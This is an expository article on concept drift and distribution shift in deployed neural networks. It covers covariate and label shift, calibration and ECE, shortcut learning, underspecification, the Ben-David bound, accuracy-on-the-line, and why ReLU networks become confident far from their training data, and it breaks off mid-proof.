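# Concept drift and unreliable uncertainty estimates in deployed neural networks

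## How data can change after a network is trained

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a predictive model's inputs and the correct answers. It can affect any model that is trained once and then kept in use. A neural network that sorts inputs into classes also outputs a probability with each answer. When conditions change, the network's accuracy can fall while those probabilities stay high, so the people who run it get no warning from its output.

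Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a network's training data and that of the data it receives in use. Drift is distribution shift that develops over time after deployment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a recent case of distribution shift in trials of Google's mammography system. Researchers first evaluated the system on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services of Britain's National Health Service, then ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites without letting it influence care. The live run revealed a distribution shift, and the system's decision threshold needed recalibration.

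### What training fits and what it assumes

In supervised learning the training data are pairs (x, y) of an input, such as a chest X-ray, and its label, such as "pneumonia". Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the standard formulation, in which every pair comes independently from one unknown probability distribution P(x, y). The goal is a function with low risk, meaning low average loss over pairs drawn from P. The risk is impossible to compute without knowing P, so training minimises the average loss on the training pairs instead.

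The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard result that the expected loss is lowest exactly when the network's output equals P(y|x), the true probability of each label given the input. Training a classifier therefore amounts to estimating P(y|x) from a fixed sample.

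Developers then measure accuracy on pairs they held back from training. If those pairs also come from P, the result estimates the network's accuracy on future pairs from P. If later data come from another distribution Q, the estimate may still hold, but the procedure does not ensure it. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, point out that nobody can correct the classifier from unlabelled data without assumptions about how the distribution changed. The names for different kinds of shift matter because each stands for an assumption about what has stayed the same.

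### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

The joint distribution factors in two directions:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

The first version describes picking an input and then a label for it, while the second describes picking a label and then an input typical of that label.

Under **covariate shift**, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a hospital's new camera may produce sharper or differently coloured images, but any given image still warrants the same diagnosis. Software updates can also change the images. *The impact of updated imaging software* treated new versions of ultrasound software as a source of drift and found that some diagnostic models coped with the update while others generalised weakly. Covariate shift can be harmful even though the relation between x and y still holds, because the network estimated that relation only from its training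 sample, and the new camera may produce images unlike any in it.

Under **label shift**, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, a disease may become rarer while the X-rays of patients who have it look the same as before. Lipton and colleagues give an example in which a disease becomes more common. A pneumonia classifier is trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, and the following January it flags 5% of patients. They suspect that the true rate is even higher, because the low rate in the training data still biases the classifier against predicting pneumonia in doubtful cases. They also say that label shift fits problems in which the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, while covariate shift fits problems in which the input causes the label.

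**Concept drift** is a change over time in P(y|x), so that the same input now calls for a different answer. Suppose that small online purchases late at night were almost always genuine. Thieves learn that such purchases pass unchallenged and begin to make them, and from then on the same record of amount, hour and merchant is much more likely to be fraud. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, give a case with no adversary in it: a change in tax law alters which taxpayers count as compliant, even if the taxpayers go on exactly as before. (Since the inputs may look the same throughout, unlabelled data cannot reveal some concept drift.)

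A change that fits one of these definitions can also fit others. Webb and colleagues imagine a factory that makes products a and b in equal numbers, each with a 10% chance of a defect. The factory then halves the defect rate of product a. This directly changes only P(y|x), but the overall defect rate P(y) also drops from 10% to 7.5%, and the share of defective items that are of type a, which belongs to P(x|y), drops from a half to a third. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, state the general rule that a change in any one of the four factors forces a change in at least one other.

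Label shift normally changes P(y|x) too. For example, a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an outbreak than outside one. Strictly speaking, label shift over time is therefore usually also concept drift. The distinction is still useful because, when P(x|y) has not changed, the new frequency of each class is enough to correct the old network's probabilities, as the last example below shows. When P(x|y) has changed, the network has to relearn the relation between inputs and labels, at least in part. The term "label shift" therefore takes precedence over "concept drift" here wherever P(x|y) is unchanged.

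These terms are used differently across the literature. Webb and colleagues, Bayram and colleagues and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) all apply "concept drift" to any change in P(x, y), and many authors call a change in P(y|x) "real" drift and a change in P(x) alone "virtual" drift. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) reserves "concept drift" for a change in P(y|x) with P(x) held constant. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines real drift by P(x|y) instead. Most authors use "prior probability shift" for label shift, but Webb and colleagues use it as another name for a change in P(y|x). From here on, "concept drift" means a change over time in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) also changes, and "drift" alone covers every kind.

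### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* describes each drift by its start point, its end point and the width between them. Sudden drift has a width of zero. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives equipment failure and the COVID-19 pandemic's effect on consumer behaviour as examples of sudden drift.

In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a while, and the new one supplies a growing share of the cases. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) gives the example of a newspaper reader who reads more and more property news as her interest in buying a flat grows. The first few cases from a new source are easy to mistake for noise, so it is hard to tell when a gradual drift began. Many authors distinguish incremental drift, in which a single distribution changes slowly and continuously,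 with no boundary between before and after, but "gradual" covers both here.

Webb and colleagues measure the magnitude of a drift by the distance between the distributions at its start and end, and its duration by the time between them. A sudden drift can therefore be much smaller than a slow one.

In recurring drift, a distribution seen earlier returns, as happens with seasons. *Learning from Data Streams* does not count predictable seasons as drift, because it treats a hot summer as part of the concept. This exclusion is reasonable for a model whose training data cover several full years and whose inputs include the date. But January data are still a distribution shift for a network trained only on August data, even though the change of season is predictable.

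### Confidence and calibration

The last layer of a classifying network produces one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, and its **confidence** is that probability, here 67%. Softmax only guarantees that the probabilities are positive and add up to one, so answers given at 67% confidence are not necessarily right 67% of the time.

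A network is **calibrated** if, for every value of p, the answers it gives with confidence p are correct with probability p. In an example from Guo and colleagues, if a network makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, then 80 should be correct. The probability is taken over the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so calibration depends on both the network and the distribution. The same network can be well calibrated on one hospital's patients and badly calibrated on another's.

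The most common summary is the **expected calibration error** (ECE). The calculation sorts predictions into groups by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and share correct in each group, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to group size. With 100 invented predictions in three groups:

| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weight × gap |
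|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 45/50 = 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18/30 = 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 11/20 = 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.065. Average confidence over all 100 predictions is 0.785 and accuracy is 0.74, a difference of 0.045. The ECE is larger because it uses absolute gaps, so the third group's underconfidence does not cancel overconfidence elsewhere.

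A low ECE does not make a network useful. If 10% of patients are ill, a network that gives every patient a 90% chance of being healthy has an ECE of zero but cannot distinguish the ill from the healthy. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was far more confident than it was accurate, while a small network of 1990s design had confidence that closely matched its accuracy. Poor calibration is not inevitable in large networks, however. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that newer families of image classifier were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

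The uncertainty behind such a probability can have two sources. **Aleatoric uncertainty** comes from randomness in the outcome, as with a coin toss. **Epistemic uncertainty** comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce; Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare it to not knowing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A confidence of 50% looks the same in both cases. However, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of data from the deployment distribution removes the uncertainty, although a single observation obtained another way would.

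### One test at two prevalences

Take a network that reads scans for a disease. Its sensitivity is 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the patients who are ill, and its specificity is 90%, meaning that it clears 90% of those who are healthy. Prevalence, the share of patients who are ill, is 10% at first and later falls to 2%. Among 1,000 patients:

| | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
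| Ill patients flagged | 90 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 of 900 | 98 of 980 |
| Flagged patients who are ill | 90 of 180 = 50% | 18 of 116 = 15.5% |
| Correct answers overall | 900 of 1,000 = 90% | 900 of 1,000 = 90% |

The network's weights have not changed. This is pure label shift, and Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift a fixed classifier gives each answer at the same rate within each class, so sensitivity and specificity hold. Accuracy also stays at 90%, because sensitivity and specificity happen to be equal. However, a positive result is now less likely to be correct. If the network assigned a probability of 50% to each flagged case, that figure was exactly right at the start and is more than three times too high at the end.

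The damage raises expected calibration error (ECE) only slightly. Suppose that before the change the network was also perfectly calibrated on the patients it cleared. Its ECE then rises from zero to only about 0.05, because the flagged patients, whose gap is 34 points, make up less than an eighth of the total. An operator monitoring accuracy alone would not see the problem, and the rise in ECE might not cause alarm either.

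When a test's sensitivity and specificity differ, a fall in prevalence can raise its overall accuracy while making a positive result less likely to be right. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, repeat an example from Germany's public health institute of a rapid COVID-19 test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. A positive result is right 81.6% of the time at 10% prevalence, but only 2.0% of the time at 0.05% prevalence. Over the same fall in prevalence, the test's overall accuracy rises from 96.2% to 98.0%. Conversely, if a fogged lens cut a network's accuracy from 90% to 70% and its confidence fell to match, the network would still be calibrated, and its operators could see the drop in accuracy from its output.

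Disease prevalence is normally low in screening. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano et al., 2026) describes a competition to find early cancer in endoscopy images, scored at a realistic ratio of 100 normal images to each abnormal one. Several of the 11 teams' systems separated normal from abnormal images well. But at the threshold that caught 90% of the abnormal images, for most systems, few of the alarms were correct.

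If P(x|y) is fixed and the new prevalence can be estimated, one can correct the old probability by converting it to odds and multiplying by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. In the scan example, the old odds are 1 to 1 and the multiplier is (2/98) ÷ (10/90), about 0.184, which gives a probability of 15.5%, matching the table. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested a correction of this kind on networks for 30 medical image tasks. They developed each network with balanced classes and then varied the imbalance in the deployment data up to 10 to 1. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance, and rescaling all the logits by one common factor, a popular way to recalibrate, did not fix this. Adding a separate offset for each class, and fitting the correction with weights based on the expected prevalences,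 kept the error close to zero. Of 53 publications that had used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

Adjusting the odds for a change in prevalence fails if the patients have also changed. If the disease becomes rarer because doctors now catch it earlier, the remaining cases may be milder and harder to see. In that case, sensitivity falls along with prevalence, and adjusting the odds will not restore it.

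## Why accuracy falls when inputs change

In the scan example, the network's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same because the patients in each class looked the same as before. Both can fall when the inputs look different, because training selects a network for low error on the training distribution, and many rules that achieve low error there fail on other distributions.

### Shortcut features

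Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from a different one. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network could classify these pictures equally well by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once location no longer matched the class.

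Larger networks have learned shortcuts from real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. They also describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and its predictions reflected how common pneumonia was at that hospital. This method works tolerably at the hospitals in the training data, but it uses little information about what pneumonia looks like.

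All three rules for stars and moons were perfect in training. When the cues are imperfect, training can actively favour the wrong one. Suppose that two classes are equally common and that each input contains two cues. The sound cue points to the right class 85% of the time, before and after any shift. The shortcut cue points to the right class 95% of the time in the training data. If the two cues err independently, the training cases divide as follows:

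| | Shortcut cue right | Shortcut cue wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cue right | 80.75% | 4.25% |
| Sound cue wrong | 14.25% | 0.75% |

The cues point to different classes in 18.5% of cases, and the shortcut cue is right in 77% of those. The most accurate rule is therefore to always follow the shortcut cue, which is right 95% of the time overall. The sound cue can still change the network's confidence but not its answer. If the correlation between the shortcut cue and the class vanishes after deployment, accuracy drops to 50%. If the correlation reverses, so that the cue is right only 5% of the time, accuracy drops to 5%. A network that used only the sound cue would have stayed at 85% in both cases. But it would have scored ten points lower on any test set from the training distribution, so a developer would probably have rejected it.

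Shortcuts can cause losses under both concept drift, as in this reversal, and covariate shift, as with a cow on a beach.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced an experiment very similar to this example, called Colored MNIST, which *Fishr* (2021) describes in detail. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using images from a standard collection. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Every digit is also either red or green. Colour matches the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. According to *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), an ordinary network reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. Guessing would have given 50%. Using colour alone would have given about 85% in training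 and 10% in the test, so the network was relying mainly on colour.

More data from the same source does not help, because it only makes the estimates of 95% and 85% more precise, and the shortcut cue still has the higher figure. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually contain many possible shortcuts, partly because some come from natural relationships, such as the one between cows and grassland. Data from a second source can help if the shortcut cue's correlation with the label is different there. The training method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* uses the difference between 90% and 80% to identify colour as an unreliable cue.

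### Networks that tie on the test set

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained on the same data often fail differently. Shortcuts alone don't explain this, because if a shortcut is the most accurate rule available, all the networks should learn it and fail in the same way. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In the two-cue example, a network that gives up the shortcut scores ten points lower on the ordinary test, but in an underspecified problem, a network that copes well with the shift may score as high as the others on that test, so the score can't be used to identify it.

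D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Each infectious person infects β others per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and remains infectious for D days on average. Early on, the number of infectious people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.45 with D = 4 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the infectious share of the population peaks at about 30% with the first pair and about 12% with the second. The forecast then depends on arbitrary choices, such as where the fitting algorithm starts its search.

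Their main experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images, and trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet. They tested all the copies on ImageNet photographs distorted at the strongest level, and on ObjectNet, a set of new photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

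| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the scores of the 50 ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much as on ordinary ones. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the best and worst copies would have been about ten points apart. The copies' small differences on the ordinary test did not reliably predict which would do better on the distorted images.

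However, all 50 copies did badly on pixelated images. Their mean accuracy fell by 56 points, far more than the copies differed from one another. Underspecification accounts for the differences between copies in this experiment, but most of the accuracy loss was common to all of them.

The same happens in medical imaging. D'Amour and colleagues trained 10 networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again differing only in their random starting weights, and tested them on images from a type of camera not used in training. The networks' AUROC, the probability of scoring a random diseased eye above a random healthy one, varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. The new-camera set was smaller (287 images versus 3,712), but in a statistical test, sample size did not appear to explain all of the extra variation (p = 0.007).

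The seed can also affect which shortcut a network learns. The same team trained copies of BERT, a language model, to score how similar two sentences are. Every copy's scores had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. But the copies differed in how strongly they linked professions with gender. The correlation between these links and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

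### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error of a two-class classifier under distribution shift. Call the training distribution the source, S, and the deployment distribution the target, T. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on each, and let H be the set of classifiers that training can choose from. Then, for every h in H:

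ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The last term, λ, is the best joint error, meaning the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. The middle term, ½ d(S, T), is the divergence. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. Since it compares classifiers only with each other, one can estimate it from unlabelled data.

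The proof has three steps. Let h* be the classifier with the best joint error.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree on the target at most ½ d(S, T) more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

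Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* making up λ.

The two-cue example shows that the bound can be close to the true error, and also why it is often loose. Suppose that H contains only two classifiers, one for each cue, and that the shortcut correlation reverses. The shortcut classifier's error is 5% before the reversal and 95% after, a sum of 1.00. The sound classifier's error is 15% both times, so λ, the smaller sum, is 0.30. The two classifiers disagree on 18.5% of source inputs and 81.5% of target inputs, so the divergence term is 0.63. For the shortcut classifier, the bound is 0.05 + 0.63 + 0.30 = 0.98, close to its true error of 0.95. For the sound classifier, whose true error is still 0.15, the bound is 0.15 + 0.63 + 0.30 = 1.08, which gives no information because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

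The bound fails for the sound classifier because the divergence depends on the whole set H, so every classifier in H gets the same penalty, however little the shift affects it. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) calls this overly conservative. The problem is worse for neural networks because their H is enormous, and some pair of networks in it will probably disagree much more on the target than on the source.

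Estimating the divergence from a finite sample also adds a term to the bound:

4 √((2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

Here, m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails, and V is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way. When V and m are both one million, this term alone is about 21.5.

Finally, estimating λ requires labels from the target. If no classifier in H does well on both distributions, as can happen under concept drift, λ is large, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good target classifier. A popular response to distribution shift is to train the network so that its internal features look alike on source and target inputs. This reduces the divergence but, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns, can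 increase λ. For example, if one hospital has a much higher proportion of ill patients than another, matching the two sets of features forces some healthy patients' features to resemble those of ill patients.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, listed 25 published bounds of this general kind and marked none of them as fully computed in the paper that proposed it. They then calculated four bounds for neural networks on a digit task and an X-ray task. In their standard form, all four were above 1. Some became tight when they first trained a network briefly on part of the data, then based the bound on how far its weights moved in the rest of training.

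The tests were also easier than most real deployments because they were designed to have pure covariate shift and overlap, meaning that every target input could also have occurred in the source. In a real deployment, a new camera may break the overlap, and operators cannot confirm pure covariate shift from unlabelled data. They therefore have to measure the drop in accuracy rather than calculate it in advance.

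### Distorted images, new images and new hospitals

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C, the source of the distorted images in the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues. It applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and pixelation, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The labels stay correct, so this is covariate shift. For each corruption, the researchers add up a network's error rates over the five levels and divide by the total for AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The average over all 15 corruptions is the network's mean corruption error. (Later researchers also used corrupted images to test calibration.)

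On clean images, AlexNet's error rate was 43.5% and ResNet-50's was 23.9%, or 55% of AlexNet's. On corrupted images, ResNet-50's mean corruption error was 77% of AlexNet's, so the newer network was still better, but by a smaller margin. The margin also depended heavily on the type of corruption. ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet when brightness changed and 89% as many under glass blur. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the extra errors that the corruptions caused, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet.

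Artificial corruptions isolate one change at a time, but networks that resist them may still fail under natural shifts. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a new ImageNet test set with no shift at all. They collected 10,000 new photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the source of the original test images, and followed the original labelling procedure. Networks' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. The best network on the original test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

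The ranking of the networks hardly changed between the old test set and the new one, and each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. If accuracy had fallen because researchers had spent nearly a decade tuning their networks to the old test set, the newest networks should have gained little on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that networks are sensitive to small differences in how people select images.

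Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later explained most of the loss in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). The drop of 11 to 14 points had remained after allowing for selection frequency, a measure of image quality based on human judgements. Engstrom and colleagues measured selection frequency again, corrected a statistical bias in the comparison, and estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The measured drops are real, but they are weaker evidence than they first seemed that networks fail on new images of equal difficulty.

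Accuracy can fall much further when images come from another hospital. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled 10 datasets with shifts from real applications. One of them, Camelyon17, contains 455,954 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to say whether the centre of each image contains tumour. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the standard experiment, training a network on images from three of the hospitals. The network correctly classified 96.6% of held-out images from those hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% of images from the other two.

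These figures come from one network, and another could have done much better or worse on this dataset. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many networks on Camelyon17. Those with about 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs for each kind of network did not remove the variation. Heavy data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, reduced it considerably. Here, unlike in the ImageNet experiment, the differences between networks are as large as the drop in accuracy.

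### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one. On many shifts, though not on Camelyon17, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. Models were usually much less accurate on the shifted distribution, but the drop could be predicted from their accuracy on the training distribution.

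The researchers first rescaled both accuracies with the inverse of the normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in one accuracy that a straight line in the other explains:

| Training data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small images of objects | A re-collected test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
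| ImageNet | The new images of Recht and colleagues | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of data from the same distribution rarely moved it off the line relating accuracy before and after the shift. The network with the best ordinary test score is therefore usually also the best choice after the shift. Methods intended to improve robustness should raise a network above the line, so that its accuracy after the shift is higher than its ordinary test score would predict. However, drawing the line requires labelled data from the new distribution.

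The Ben-David bound does not predict such a line, since it can only limit how far apart the two accuracies are. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that does. The inputs of two classes form two round clouds in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres of the clouds by α, multiplies the width of the clouds by γ, and moves the centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one that a given linear classifier uses, so the random movement hardly matters. The result is approximately:

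Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 81.5%, and one with 99% falls to about 94.8%. Every classifier that was better than guessing loses accuracy, but their ranking by accuracy stays the same.

Exceptions to this relation can occur when the model's assumptions fail. One assumption is that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. An adversary who knows the classifier can choose a direction that hurts that specific classifier, so accuracy losses from fraud may be harder to predict than losses from fog. The relation can also break down if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images, and found that R² was only 0.44 with the same amount of noise in every pixel but 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations as the images.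 The relation was also weak, with an R² of 0.536, for networks trained from scratch to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras and tested on cameras in new places.

The line is compatible with the finding that 50 copies of ResNet-50 differed unpredictably on distorted images, because the models on the line differ by tens of points on the ordinary test, while the 50 copies differed by tenths of a point. A ten-point lead on the ordinary test is therefore good evidence that a model will also be more accurate after many kinds of shift, but a lead of a tenth of a point is almost no evidence of this.

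### What pretraining changes

Pretraining means training a network on a large general collection before training it further on the task itself, which is called fine-tuning. One reason to expect this to help is that the general collection may include inputs missing from the task's own data. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, pixelation lowered the accuracy of the pretrained BiT by 31 points and that of ResNet-50 by 56. BiT was also a larger network, so its additional data may not explain the whole difference. Pretraining did not remove underspecification either. The accuracy of the BiT copies varied about 20 times as much on images with altered contrast as on ordinary ones.

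Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy both before and after a shift. On the CIFAR-10 re-collections and the satellite images, the same line related the two accuracies for pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch, so pretraining improved accuracy after the shift by about as much as the improvement before it predicted. On the animal photographs, pretrained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with new camera positions but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above. On Camelyon17, ImageNet pretraining did not make accuracy at the new hospital any more predictable.

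Training on a task, including fine-tuning, may make a network less accurate on new inputs by tying it to peculiarities of that task's data. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning and found that their accuracy differed less between the original and re-collected test sets than that of networks trained on CIFAR-10. A gap remained, although people do about equally well on both sets.

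These experiments date from 2020 and 2021, and developers have since pretrained networks on much larger image collections. Blur and pixelation are common in photographs from the web, so larger collections have probably made them less of a problem. This is less likely for one hospital's staining method, which a general collection may not contain at all. The 2026 result on Camelyon17 does not show whether larger collections help with staining differences, because that network was not pretrained.

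### Decay over time

Many standard evaluations cannot detect a loss of accuracy over time. If a developer collects records over three years and picks the test set at random, most test records will come from the same weeks as some training records. The test then measures accuracy within the training period, but the network's operators need to know how accurate it will be next year. Training on the earlier records and testing on the latest ones gives a better estimate of that.

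*TabReD* (2024) examined datasets commonly used to compare methods for tabular data, such as customer or sales records. It found 53 that might contain drift because their data was collected over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to split the data by date. The paper therefore introduced a benchmark in which every dataset has timestamps, including one on how long restaurants take to cook an order.

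*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) compared different ways of splitting the TabReD data. On one of the eight datasets, under the original split by date, every neural network's results varied at least three times as much as any tree-based method's. On another, a tree-based method's results varied the most. An operator who retrains a network on such data may therefore see its performance change for reasons unrelated to drift.

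Other benchmarks cover images and text. *Wild-Time* (2022) collects seven datasets with natural changes over time and includes a procedure for testing methods that update a model as new data arrive. The satellite images in WILDS also change over time, but the effect of time is hard to separate from that of place. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a network correctly classified 55.3% of images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa. An average over all regions would have hidden much of this difference.

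*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* tested four models on each of 32 datasets and observed degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations. It plotted each model's relative squared error, which was close to 1.0 just after training, against the model's age. In some cases the error grew gradually, sometimes with temporary improvement, and in others the growth was sudden and explosive. The 91% counts all of these patterns, not only models that became unusable. Some models also performed very well on data that drifted, so the rate of ageing depends on the model as well as the data.

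Accuracy does not always fall noticeably over time. Koh and colleagues tested whether models could classify reviews as positive or negative across product categories and time for Amazon, and across users and time for Yelp. They found no appreciable drop in accuracy from these shifts. One plausible reason is that the words people use to praise or criticise a product change slowly. Performance on one hospital dataset also declined little after 2018.

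Koh and colleagues left datasets out of the main WILDS benchmark if the shift did not cause a substantial drop in performance. The benchmark can therefore show how large a drop can be, but not how often shifts cause one.

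## Why a network can be confident about unfamiliar inputs

Confidence usually falls when inputs become unfamiliar, but often by less than accuracy does, and on some inputs it rises to nearly 100%.

### Softmax has no output for "none of these"

The probabilities from softmax cover only the classes in the training data. If those classes are cats, dogs and horses, the three probabilities for a photograph of a lorry still add up to one. The least confident output possible is a third for each animal, and for a network with only two classes it is a half for each.

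Softmax probabilities also depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities as the 2, 1 and 0 of the earlier example, because subtracting ten from every logit divides every exponential by the same number. If a high logit meant a strong resemblance to a class, the negative logits would describe an image that looked little like any of the animals, though slightly more like a cat than a dog, and the network's confidence would still be 67%.

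A classifier is trained to estimate P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. It has no output for P(x), which would indicate how common such inputs were in training. A developer could add an "other" class, but the network would need training examples of it. If the existing classes are cat, dog and horse, no sample covers everything else.

### Far from the data, confidence approaches 100%

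Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that networks built from linear layers and ReLUs give almost certain predictions for almost any input if the input is scaled up far enough. A ReLU is the function max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

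Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The proof uses this scaling and has three steps.

1. The regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it. The moving input therefore cannot leave a region and come back later. Since there are finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
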